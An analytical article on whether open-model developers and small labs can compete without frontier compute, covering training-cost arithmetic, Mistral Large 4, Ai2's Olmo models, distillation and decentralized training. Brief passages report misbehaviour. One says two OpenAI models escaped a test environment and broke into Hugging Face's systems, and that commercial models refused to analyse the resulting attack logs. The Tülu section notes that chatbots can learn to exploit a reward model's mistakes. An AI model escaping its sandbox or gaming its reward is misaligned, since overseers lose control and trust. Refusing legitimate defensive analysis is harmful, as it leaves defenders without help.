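# Can open-source developers and small labs compete without frontier compute?

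## Who the small labs are and what they claim

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few other companies build the world's most capable AI models. People in the field call these companies and their best models the frontier. Frontier companies use enormous amounts of computing work, or compute, to train, test and run their models. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and hours. Many other developers work with a small fraction of that compute, including Mistral, a company in Paris; the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle; Nous Research, an American startup; and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download models.

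People at all four have argued that a developer with few chips still has a chance, whether by training more efficiently, letting anyone download the result, or sharing the work. Commentators often treat these arguments as one, but the four promise different things.

### What labs use compute for

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers first cut the training text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. A rule of thumb then gives the cost of a training run:

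C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

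Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the parameters. For these models, N counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the rule is enough to train on roughly 18 trillion tokens. That much compute would take 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips nearly eight months, with each chip performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

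That is only the final run. Before it, a lab trains many trial models to find out which data and designs work, and whether they still work at larger scale. Most of the compute spending at AI labs goes to these experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs that can study what frontier labs have already done, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. The price of one successful run, which tends to be the number in headlines, therefore leaves out most of the cost of developing the model. Serving users after release also takes compute, about 2 × N operations for every token the model reads or writes. A lab that is short of chips has to divide them among experiments, final runs and serving users.

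### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed, or proprietary, model is available only through its owner's service. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are an example. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). Ai2's Olmo 3 is the standard example.

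A user who has only a model's weights can run it on private machines and adapt it, but can't repeat the training or check what data the model learned from. Most "open" releases include only the weights. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It does mention a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Nearly everyone in the dispute follows everyday usage and calls all of these releases "open source".

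### The moat and the GPU-poor

The dispute took its present shape in 2023, with two documents that SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip industry, published a few months apart. In May, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, reproduced a leaked memo by a Google researcher. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and dated the memo's circulation inside Google to early April. (Its timeline runs to 15 April, so the leaked copy is probably a slightly later version.)

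Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, or "moat." Someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in early March, and within weeks outsiders had it running on laptops and had turned it into chatbots for $100 to $300 each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of adjustments to them. Sernau wrote that this shrinks the update by a factor of up to several thousand. People can also add their updates on top of one another's. Sernau expected these cheap improvements to accumulate and overtake giant models that their owners must periodically retrain from scratch, and wrote that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed course.

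Some of the evidence was thin. One chatbot's claim to parity was based on grades from GPT-4, a method Sernau called suspect. More importantly, most of the projects started from weights that Meta had paid to train. Sernau recognized this and called Meta the one clear winner, but the reliance on Meta's weights makes the memo a better argument for cheap adaptation than for cheap training. Patel and Ahmad said in their preface that they disagreed with the memo.

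The other document, *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, August 2023), was much ruder. It divided AI developers into the GPU-rich and the GPU-poor, after the graphics processors (GPUs) that train most models. The GPU-rich were the handful of firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips. The well-known firms it named as GPU-poor were Hugging Face, Databricks (which had just bought the model developer MosaicML) and Together. Mistral, Ai2 and Nous are not on that list, although the post dismisses European startups as a group.

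Much of Patel and Nishball's complaint was about how the GPU-poor spent their time. The two wrote that these developers were tuning small models on chips with too little memory and chasing leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. They wanted the GPU-poor to build mixtures of experts, better tests and clean training sets of more than 10 trillion tokens, and saw no other way for open source to compete. So even these critics thought large efficiency gains were possible. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts with a training set of about 10 trillion tokens or more, later matched their recommendations fairly well.

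### How large the handicap is

In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI had spent even more. Epoch AI calls labs with around a tenth of a frontier company's compute "compute-poor". Ai2 and Nous almost certainly have less compute than either Chinese lab.

According to Epoch AI, efficiency can close such a gap only if it helps the compute-poor lab much more than the compute-rich one. If a published method halves the compute needed for training and every lab adopts it, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute still has a tenth. Epoch AI allows that scarcity pushes labs towards risky, compute-saving designs, but rich labs can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek do, after adjusting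 for purchasing power. From limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses that compute-poor labs probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier.

### Surpass, keep pace, or good enough

Small labs and their allies have broadly made three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that open models will surpass frontier models. A weaker claim is that they will keep pace at a steady lag, and the weakest is that they are good enough to be chosen for many uses without matching the frontier.

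Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known of the boldest claims in January 2025, about DeepSeek. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave a reason the same week, telling the New York Times that in a technology race "the best way to compete is to share code", in a passage reprinted on Open Source Ecology's *Open AI* page. The idea makes most sense when applied to experiments, because a lab that can read another lab's results does not have to repeat its trials.

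By August 2026 Delangue was saying that Chinese developers already dominated open models and that he "wouldn't be surprised if they start dominating at the frontier" by the end of 2026 or in 2027. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that he attributed their success to building on each other's work and faulted the big American labs for "building in silos". Stan remarks that this view is convenient for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. But OpenAI can read a published method as easily as Moonshot can, so sharing gives open labs an advantage only if they gain more from one another's work than a secretive rival gains from reading all of it and running ten times as many experiments.

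The startup Nous Research shares the ambition, but its argument is about who holds power. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* objects to leaving superintelligence to "a few corporations and oligarchs" and proposes pooling hardware, from data-centre chips to gaming cards, in one training network. The stated goal is open-source superintelligence, but the announcement doesn't forecast when or whether training on pooled chips would overtake the frontier.

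The more modest claim is that small labs can keep pace. Mozilla makes a version of it, describing a gap between open and closed models that "resets every release cycle". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described how a new company might get into that position in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, an interview with the investor Elad Gil. "We first focused on efficiency," he said. Once Mistral had achieved that, it raised more money and started to scale. It had trained its first model, Mistral 7B, on about 500 GPUs, a fortieth of SemiAnalysis's threshold for the GPU-rich, with squads of around five people. Mensch said that efficiency got the company started on little capital, but that the more powerful models would come from "pouring more computes" into them. His account differs from the common one, in which Mistral is proof that compute matters less than the giants suppose.

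Mistral 7B was itself a bet that a model could be good enough without being the best. Mensch had noticed developers building on Meta's smallest LLaMA, thought it too weak, and aimed to make a much better model of the same size that was cheap and quick to run. Most of the commercial case for open models now rests on being good enough at a lower price. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less on routine tasks. Delangue sometimes makes this case too, though at other times he predicts that open models will win. He told Turing Post that comparing open weights with a closed service is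 like comparing an engine with a car, since the service wraps its model in tools and sometimes in other models. Comparisons are therefore more useful when they specify what an open model is worse at and at what cost.

Delangue got an unusually good example in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial American models refused to process the attack logs, which were full of live exploit code, so Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, running on its own machines. GLM 5.2 comes from Zhipu AI, one of the two labs that Anthropic had outspent tenfold. Stan treats the incident as support for the case against silos. It seems better evidence for the narrower claim that a model one controls can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses the task.

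Ai2 fits the scheme least well, because it is not mainly trying to win customers. Its first Olmo paper, in 2024, was subtitled *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does need to see its data and how the model changed during training, which they can't get from a closed service or from weights alone. To be useful to them, Olmo has to be good enough to be worth studying, but it does not have to beat Claude.

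### Open is not the same as small

Almost all of these claims are about open models, which do not all come from small labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Amazon and Nvidia all release weights, and none of them is small. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have little compute compared with OpenAI, but they have far more than a nonprofit or a group of volunteers could obtain. Hugging Face found that Chinese labs held the top spot among open models, by both size and ability, in nearly every month of 2026. Fortune (2026) lists Meta and Thinking Machines Lab as the most notable recent American challengers.

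Nvidia is the extreme case of an open developer with a large budget. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the company the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. In a joint CNBC interview, *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), Delangue called it only "the largest American contributor". Huang added that Nvidia also publishes the training data and scripts needed to reproduce its models, so even full openness is no sign of a small budget. Although Delangue had argued that sharing code was the best way to compete, he explained the sale by saying that open-source AI "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility".

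If the best open models come from rich companies, the standing of open models depends on those companies' decisions. Epoch AI's favourite example is Meta. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in 2024 calling open source the path forward, but Meta then appeared to back away from it, and by April 2026 it was reportedly planning to open its next models "eventually". Nvidia's commitment also looks less certain. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, with the purchase of Hugging Face still pending (Le Monde Informatique, *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia still has a business reason to support open models, because they keep its sales from depending on a few giant customers who might design their own chips. Even so, Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects that Huang's funding for open models "will very likely dry up".

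## Getting more from each chip: efficient training at Mistral and Ai2

A lab that can't afford more chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so the lab can use fewer parameters for each token or learn as much from fewer tokens. Mistral's largest models rely mainly on the first approach, and Ai2 has worked mostly on the second.

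### How a mixture of experts saves compute

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral previewed in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. (For the version released three weeks later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion.)

An ordinary language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token draw on the tokens before it. A feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters, then processes the token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces that one network with many separate ones, the experts. For each token, the layer then works like this:

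1. A small network called the router gives every expert a score.
2. The layer picks the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn during training how to divide the work.

Training Large 4 therefore takes about 6 × 49 billion, or 3 × 10¹¹, operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about twenty times as many, because it uses all its parameters for every token. But it would probably also be a better model, so the saving is less than twentyfold when Large 4 is compared with a smaller dense model of equal quality.

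The design also saves no memory. The router might send the next token to any of the experts, so the chips have to hold all trillion parameters, which take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each. Even the compressed version Mistral released, with the parameters rounded to fewer bits, needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 GPUs, according to Stanciuc. Because the experts are on different chips, the chips spend time passing tokens to each other, and some sit idle if the router sends too much work to a few experts.

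Users pay for whole answers, so a low cost per token doesn't help much if the model needs many tokens. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running cost the biggest flaw of the Large 4 preview. When Mistral released the weights, it reported that the improved model used 47% fewer tokens per coding task than the Chinese model GLM-5.3, with about the same score.

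### How much compute Large 4 took

Mistral trained the model on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs for roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*. That is enough for a rough estimate. Nvidia rates each of these GPUs at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips averaged 35% of that (an assumption), the total is:

4,000 GPUs × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

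This estimate may be too high. By the 6 × N × D rule, that much compute would be enough to train the model on 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models used about 36 trillion, which was unusually large for 2025. With 36 trillion tokens, Large 4 would have needed only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the other hand, if Mistral trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips' top speed was twice as high. I think 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a reasonable guess.

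Frontier companies don't publish comparable numbers for their current models. Epoch AI's "speculative guesstimate" for OpenAI's 2024 model o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral's largest run therefore probably used about half as much compute as o1 did some two years earlier, though several times as much as DeepSeek-R1. Frontier runs have almost certainly grown since o1, which would make the current gap between Mistral and the frontier much larger than a factor of two.

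### Mistral's growing appetite for chips

Mistral used about 500 GPUs to train its 7B model in 2023. For Large 3, in December 2025, it used 3,000 Nvidia H200s (Mistral, 2025). That model had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. For Large 4, Mistral used 4,000 newer GPUs, each about two and a half times as fast as an H200, so the whole cluster was roughly three times as powerful.

Mistral also owns more of its hardware now. It used to rent GPUs from cloud companies. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre south of Paris, with room for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs and 44 megawatts of power, Vucense (2026) reports. Those chips alone could do about as much arithmetic as 35,000 H100s, which would have put Mistral comfortably among SemiAnalysis's GPU-rich in 2023. The standard has risen since then, and Epoch AI expects frontier labs to have data centres with millions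 of GPUs soon. Mistral plans to build up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, more than twenty times the power of the Paris site, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

Mistral's funding has grown in the same way. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral on its fundraising, lists rounds of €105 million and €385 million in 2023, €600 million in 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. In September 2026 the company raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reports that Samsung led the round and that one of the co-leads was a fund the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Orrick says the money is for frontier research, more compute for training, infrastructure and commercial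 growth.

Mistral now supplies compute as well as developing models, so some of its chips serve other companies. StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026) mentions a multibillion-dollar agreement that gives Microsoft access to Mistral's GPUs in Europe. Mistral also announced in August that it would host GLM-5.2, a competitor's model, for its customers.

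This is consistent with Mensch's view that efficiency comes first and scale second. But a company that raises €3 billion partly to buy compute is poor evidence that a lab can do without it. Mistral itself wrote in August, "Open intelligence is inseparable from the compute beneath it."

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, from 28% to 41%. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for successful attempts. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that he expected further gains as the company added training capacity. At its preview, the model still trailed several Chinese open models in independent tests (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

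### Olmo 3 and its budget

Ai2 is a better test of what efficiency can do by itself, because it has never had compute on Mistral's scale. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both are dense models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how Ai2 trained the larger one:

- **Pretraining:** 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text.
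- **Midtraining:** two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on better data with more maths, code and question answering. Ai2 then merged the two resulting models into one.
- **Long-context extension:** 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that the model could handle up to 65,000 tokens at once.
- **Post-training:** worked examples of reasoning, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

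Everything before post-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, which is around a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and roughly a twentieth to a tenth of Large 4's total.

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The chips ran at about 41% of their rated speed, which is respectable, but they didn't run all the time. At the speed Ai2 measured, they could have processed nearly 7 trillion tokens during the pretraining period, but they processed only 5.5 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to crashes and other engineering problems.

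The $2.75 million also leaves out most of the research. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one. Experiments take up most of a lab's compute, so running them on small models may have saved Ai2 the most. In its largest data experiments, Ai2 trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using less than a thousandth of the compute of the final run.

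Such small models fail hard maths and coding questions whatever data they learn from, so their scores don't show which data is better. Ai2 instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when the model would not have produced it. This probability improves smoothly long before the score does. Ai2 also grouped similar tests and dropped the noisiest ones, to avoid choosing data based on luck.

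### Olmo 3 against Qwen

The natural rival is Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size that Alibaba had released about seven months earlier. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3.1 Think, a version of Olmo 3 with three more weeks of reinforcement learning:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
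| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, and because the two models are the same size, it also took about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's summary that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks is too generous as an overall verdict. Ettinger and colleagues wrote only that Olmo 3 was "narrowing the gap" to Qwen 3.

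Some of the sixfold saving probably comes from stopping training early, which any lab can do. Each additional trillion tokens improves a model less than the one before, so a lab that stops at 6 trillion instead of 36 trillion gives up much less than five-sixths of the benefit. Epoch AI adds that Ai2's pipeline included training on other models' outputs, so it treats sixfold as an upper bound on the gain from that technique.

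Ai2 also held back four tests until it had finished developing the base model (the model before post-training). Olmo 3 scored lower than Qwen 2.5 32B, an older Alibaba model, on all four, in some cases by a wide margin. It scored 49.7 against Qwen's 61.1 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 21.8 against 40.3 on a programming test. On the maths tests Ai2 had used during development, the gap was under three points. Ai2 may have tuned its data to those tests. Qwen's training data is secret, though, so nobody outside Alibaba can rule out that it contained some of the test questions.

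Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for Olmo, was blunter in *Farewell Ai2*, which he wrote on Interconnects as he left the institute in 2026. He described its work as "obviously being far from the frontier in performance (even when within size buckets)". This is harsher than the table suggests, but Qwen 3 dated from spring 2025, and a lab could come close to it and still be well behind the frontier by 2026. Olmo 3 was also late, since Ai2 had originally hoped to release it by June or July 2025.

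### Learning more from each token

Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 released in March 2026, demonstrates an efficiency gain more cleanly. An attention layer compares each new token with earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token. This takes less computation, but the layer is bad at recalling exact details because everything has to fit in that memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Olmo Hybrid*, using three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

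The recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet. Their memory is a grid of numbers, S, which changes with each token t:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + vₜ kₜᵀ

The layer turns each token into a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, the content to store there. The number α, between 0 and 1, fades the old memory. The term in brackets changes what the memory already holds at address k, by an amount that depends on β, and the last term writes the new content. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The 2 lets the layer flip an old entry's sign instead of only shrinking the entry, which helps it keep track of things that switch back and forth, such as whether a door is open or closed.

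Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid model in nearly the same way as Olmo 3 7B, which makes the comparison closer than those behind most published efficiency claims. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 at predicting web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and matched its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The two models use about the same compute per token, so the compute savings are about as large. But after pretraining, the hybrid was worse at code. It caught up on the main coding tests after midtraining, but was still no better than Olmo 3 on the coding and maths tests that Ai2 had held out.

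### Who gains from an efficiency gain

If a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute adopts the hybrid design first, a 35% saving lets each of its chips do the work of about one and a half, so the rival's advantage falls from 10 times to about 6.5. Once the rival adopts the design too, its advantage returns to 10 times. Epoch AI raised this problem, and it applies especially to Ai2, which publishes its code and training logs for anyone to use. The hybrid idea also wasn't exclusive to Ai2, since Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot had all trained hybrids before it did.

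Some efficiency improvements favour developers with more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, whose advantage over older designs grew with training compute.

A small lab that discovers a new method gets a head start. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Epoch AI is describing small labs copying large ones, but large labs copying small ones face the same delay. The lab that makes a discovery first therefore keeps its advantage for about one training cycle, after which it needs another discovery to stay ahead.

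The best reply is that a shortage of compute might lead labs to those discoveries, especially if frontier labs prefer training methods they trust for their enormous runs. The usual example is DeepSeek, which developed a form of attention that needs less memory (MLA) and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute (GRPO). Epoch AI counts both as signs of great research taste.

The wider record is less encouraging. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ai2's choices don't fit the theory well either. Olmo 3 kept the dense design of Olmo 2, with largely the same settings, and Ai2 tried the riskier hybrid only at 7 billion parameters. This caution makes sense for a lab that has one chance at a large run, since a failed 56-day run would have wasted much of Ai2's year, whereas a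 frontier company can run many trials before it commits. Scarce compute gives a lab a reason to take risks but also makes failure much worse, and it isn't obvious which effect is usually stronger.

### Ai2 after Olmo 3

Rivals can also hire the people who know how to train efficiently. In March 2026, Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive to work on large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on compute. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told the news site GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

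Farhadi went to Microsoft, and others followed. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff there, including the core of the Olmo team. Eight of the ten it named co-wrote the Olmo 3 paper. They joined a group that builds Microsoft's own advanced models. Ai2's funding was changing at the same time. Its main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, had stopped giving it an overall annual budget and now considers individual proposals instead.

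Public money has given the remaining staff some security. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are backing a $152 million, five-year programme at Ai2 to build open models for scientific research. Noah Smith, a senior research director who stayed, leads the programme, and its new computing cluster came online in the spring. The budget averages about $30 million a year, enough for around eleven final training runs the size of Olmo 3's if Ai2 spent it on nothing else. In September, Mistral raised about twenty times the programme's entire budget.

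Ai2's language models since Olmo 3 have been cheaper projects. Olmo 3.1 Think took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly $230,000 at the same hourly rate. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters rather than 32 billion. Lambert wrote that he never got another big post-training project started at Ai2 after Olmo 3. He thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind the leading labs as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

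## Sharing the work: released weights, distillation and training over the internet

A lab that can't afford a training run the size of Olmo 3's can still use other people's compute. It can start from a model another company has trained, train on a stronger model's answers, or borrow chips from volunteers and data centres over the internet.

### Building on released weights

Pretraining takes most of the compute in a typical final run, and a developer who downloads a base model skips it. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 32B on about 18 trillion tokens, which took around 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. Training the finished model on another 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 4,500 times less.

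Nous Research made its name this way. Developers had downloaded its Hermes models over 50 million times when it announced Psyche, its network for training over the internet. A recent version, Hermes 4.3, starts from Seed-OSS-36B, a base model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Nous's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Hermes 4.3 nearly matches Hermes 4 70B at half the size and beats all popular models, open and closed, on a test of whether a model helps with requests that others refuse. Its willingness to help comes from Nous's post-training. ByteDance's base model probably explains much of its performance at the smaller size, because Nous had already judged Seed-OSS better at reasoning and using tools than Meta's Llama models, on which it built Hermes 4 70B.

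Ai2's Tülu 3, from autumn 2024, contributed more original work. Lambert recalled on Interconnects that the goal was to take Meta's Llama 3 base model and beat Meta's own post-training. The project also named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions, and earns a reward only when its answer passes. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots had mostly relied on a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer, and the chatbot could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

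Checkable rewards soon became central to training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ai2 benefited less than it might have. Lambert admits it was "too slow to react to reasoning models", even though it had been doing similar work. Most later academic research on RLVR used Alibaba's Qwen models because they were strong at maths and code.

Developers also need more than a model's weights to repeat its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training, but not the data or the training code. Within days Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts. It planned to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, then R1's reinforcement learning, and finally the whole process of turning a base model into a reasoning model. By May 2025 the project had finished the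 first step, publishing 350,000 checked examples of R1's reasoning and a 7-billion-parameter model about as good as DeepSeek's own small model of that size. It had not matched R1, and even the step it finished depended on DeepSeek's release, because all the examples came from R1.

Published recipes also go out of date quickly. Lambert judged in mid-2026 that fully open post-training was falling further behind. He was thinking of how fast all labs, open and closed, were improving newer methods. These included training agents to carry out long tasks and on-policy distillation, in which a model makes its own attempts and a stronger model corrects them.

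Lambert argues that open science is valuable even if open labs don't catch up. He regards Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because a published recipe lets hundreds of outside researchers change one part and test the effect, in more experiments than Ai2 could ever run itself. He also argues that open research trains the next generation of scientists and supplies the terms people use to understand AI, such as RLVR.

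### Learning from a stronger model

Open-R1's first step was an example of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher":

1. The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems.
2. The teacher answers them, writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer throws away bad answers, using an automatic check where one exists.
4. The student trains to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, just as it learned to predict ordinary text.

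Distillation, in its original and stricter sense, trains a student model on the probability a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Most closed services don't give that much access, so a lab copying a closed model usually has to train on the text that model generates.

The method saves compute because the teacher has already found reasoning that works. A student can learn from one good solution that the teacher may have needed many failed attempts to discover. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens. One pass over that much text with a 32-billion-parameter student would take 500 H100s about an hour, against nearly eight months for R1 itself. (This leaves out the cost of generating the text, and the student's own pretraining.)

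Epoch AI compared R1 with Qwen2.5 models that had learned from it:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
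| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of R1's score on MATH but less of it on AIME and GPQA. Even the largest student scored more than nine points below R1 on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, and the smallest scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. The 32B student has about as many active parameters as R1, so it isn't much cheaper per token to run, but it needs far less memory because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

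Epoch AI found that the estimated compute saving also depends heavily on the test. Distillation seemed to reduce the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. As a broader measure, Epoch AI looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts. From this and the Olmo 3 result, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a wide range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

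Even after distillation, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own mistakes, to reason well on many kinds of task. A compute-poor lab therefore still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the model's attempts at them. Frontier companies can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers.

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what distilling R1 requires. Lambert thought that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If the accusation is right, Chinese open models owe some of their success to a closed lab's compute, which makes that success weaker evidence that compute matters little.

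Distillation requires a teacher model that is better than the student, so by itself it can help a lab catch up but not overtake. It could still help a lab overtake later, because a lab that reaches the frontier cheaply can spend the money it saved on new research. At that point, though, the lab needs discoveries of its own.

### Compressing what the chips exchange

Pooling chips over the internet looks more promising for competing at full scale, because it could in principle add new compute. The main obstacle is communication between machines. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine has a copy of the model and works on different text. At each step, it calculates a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter, used to adjust that parameter. The machines then average their gradients before the next step. Fast cables make this easy inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far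 can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Nous's answer is a pair of related methods, DeMo and DisTrO. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, start from momentum, a running total of recent gradients that many training methods use to smooth out their updates. Normally every machine has the same momentum. In DeMo each machine keeps its own, M, and at each step does the following:

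1. It adds the new gradient G to its fading momentum: M ← βM + G, where β is slightly less than 1.
2. It cuts M into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each. This rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does with an image.
3. It keeps only the k largest wave components in each block, Q, and sends their sizes and positions to the other machines.
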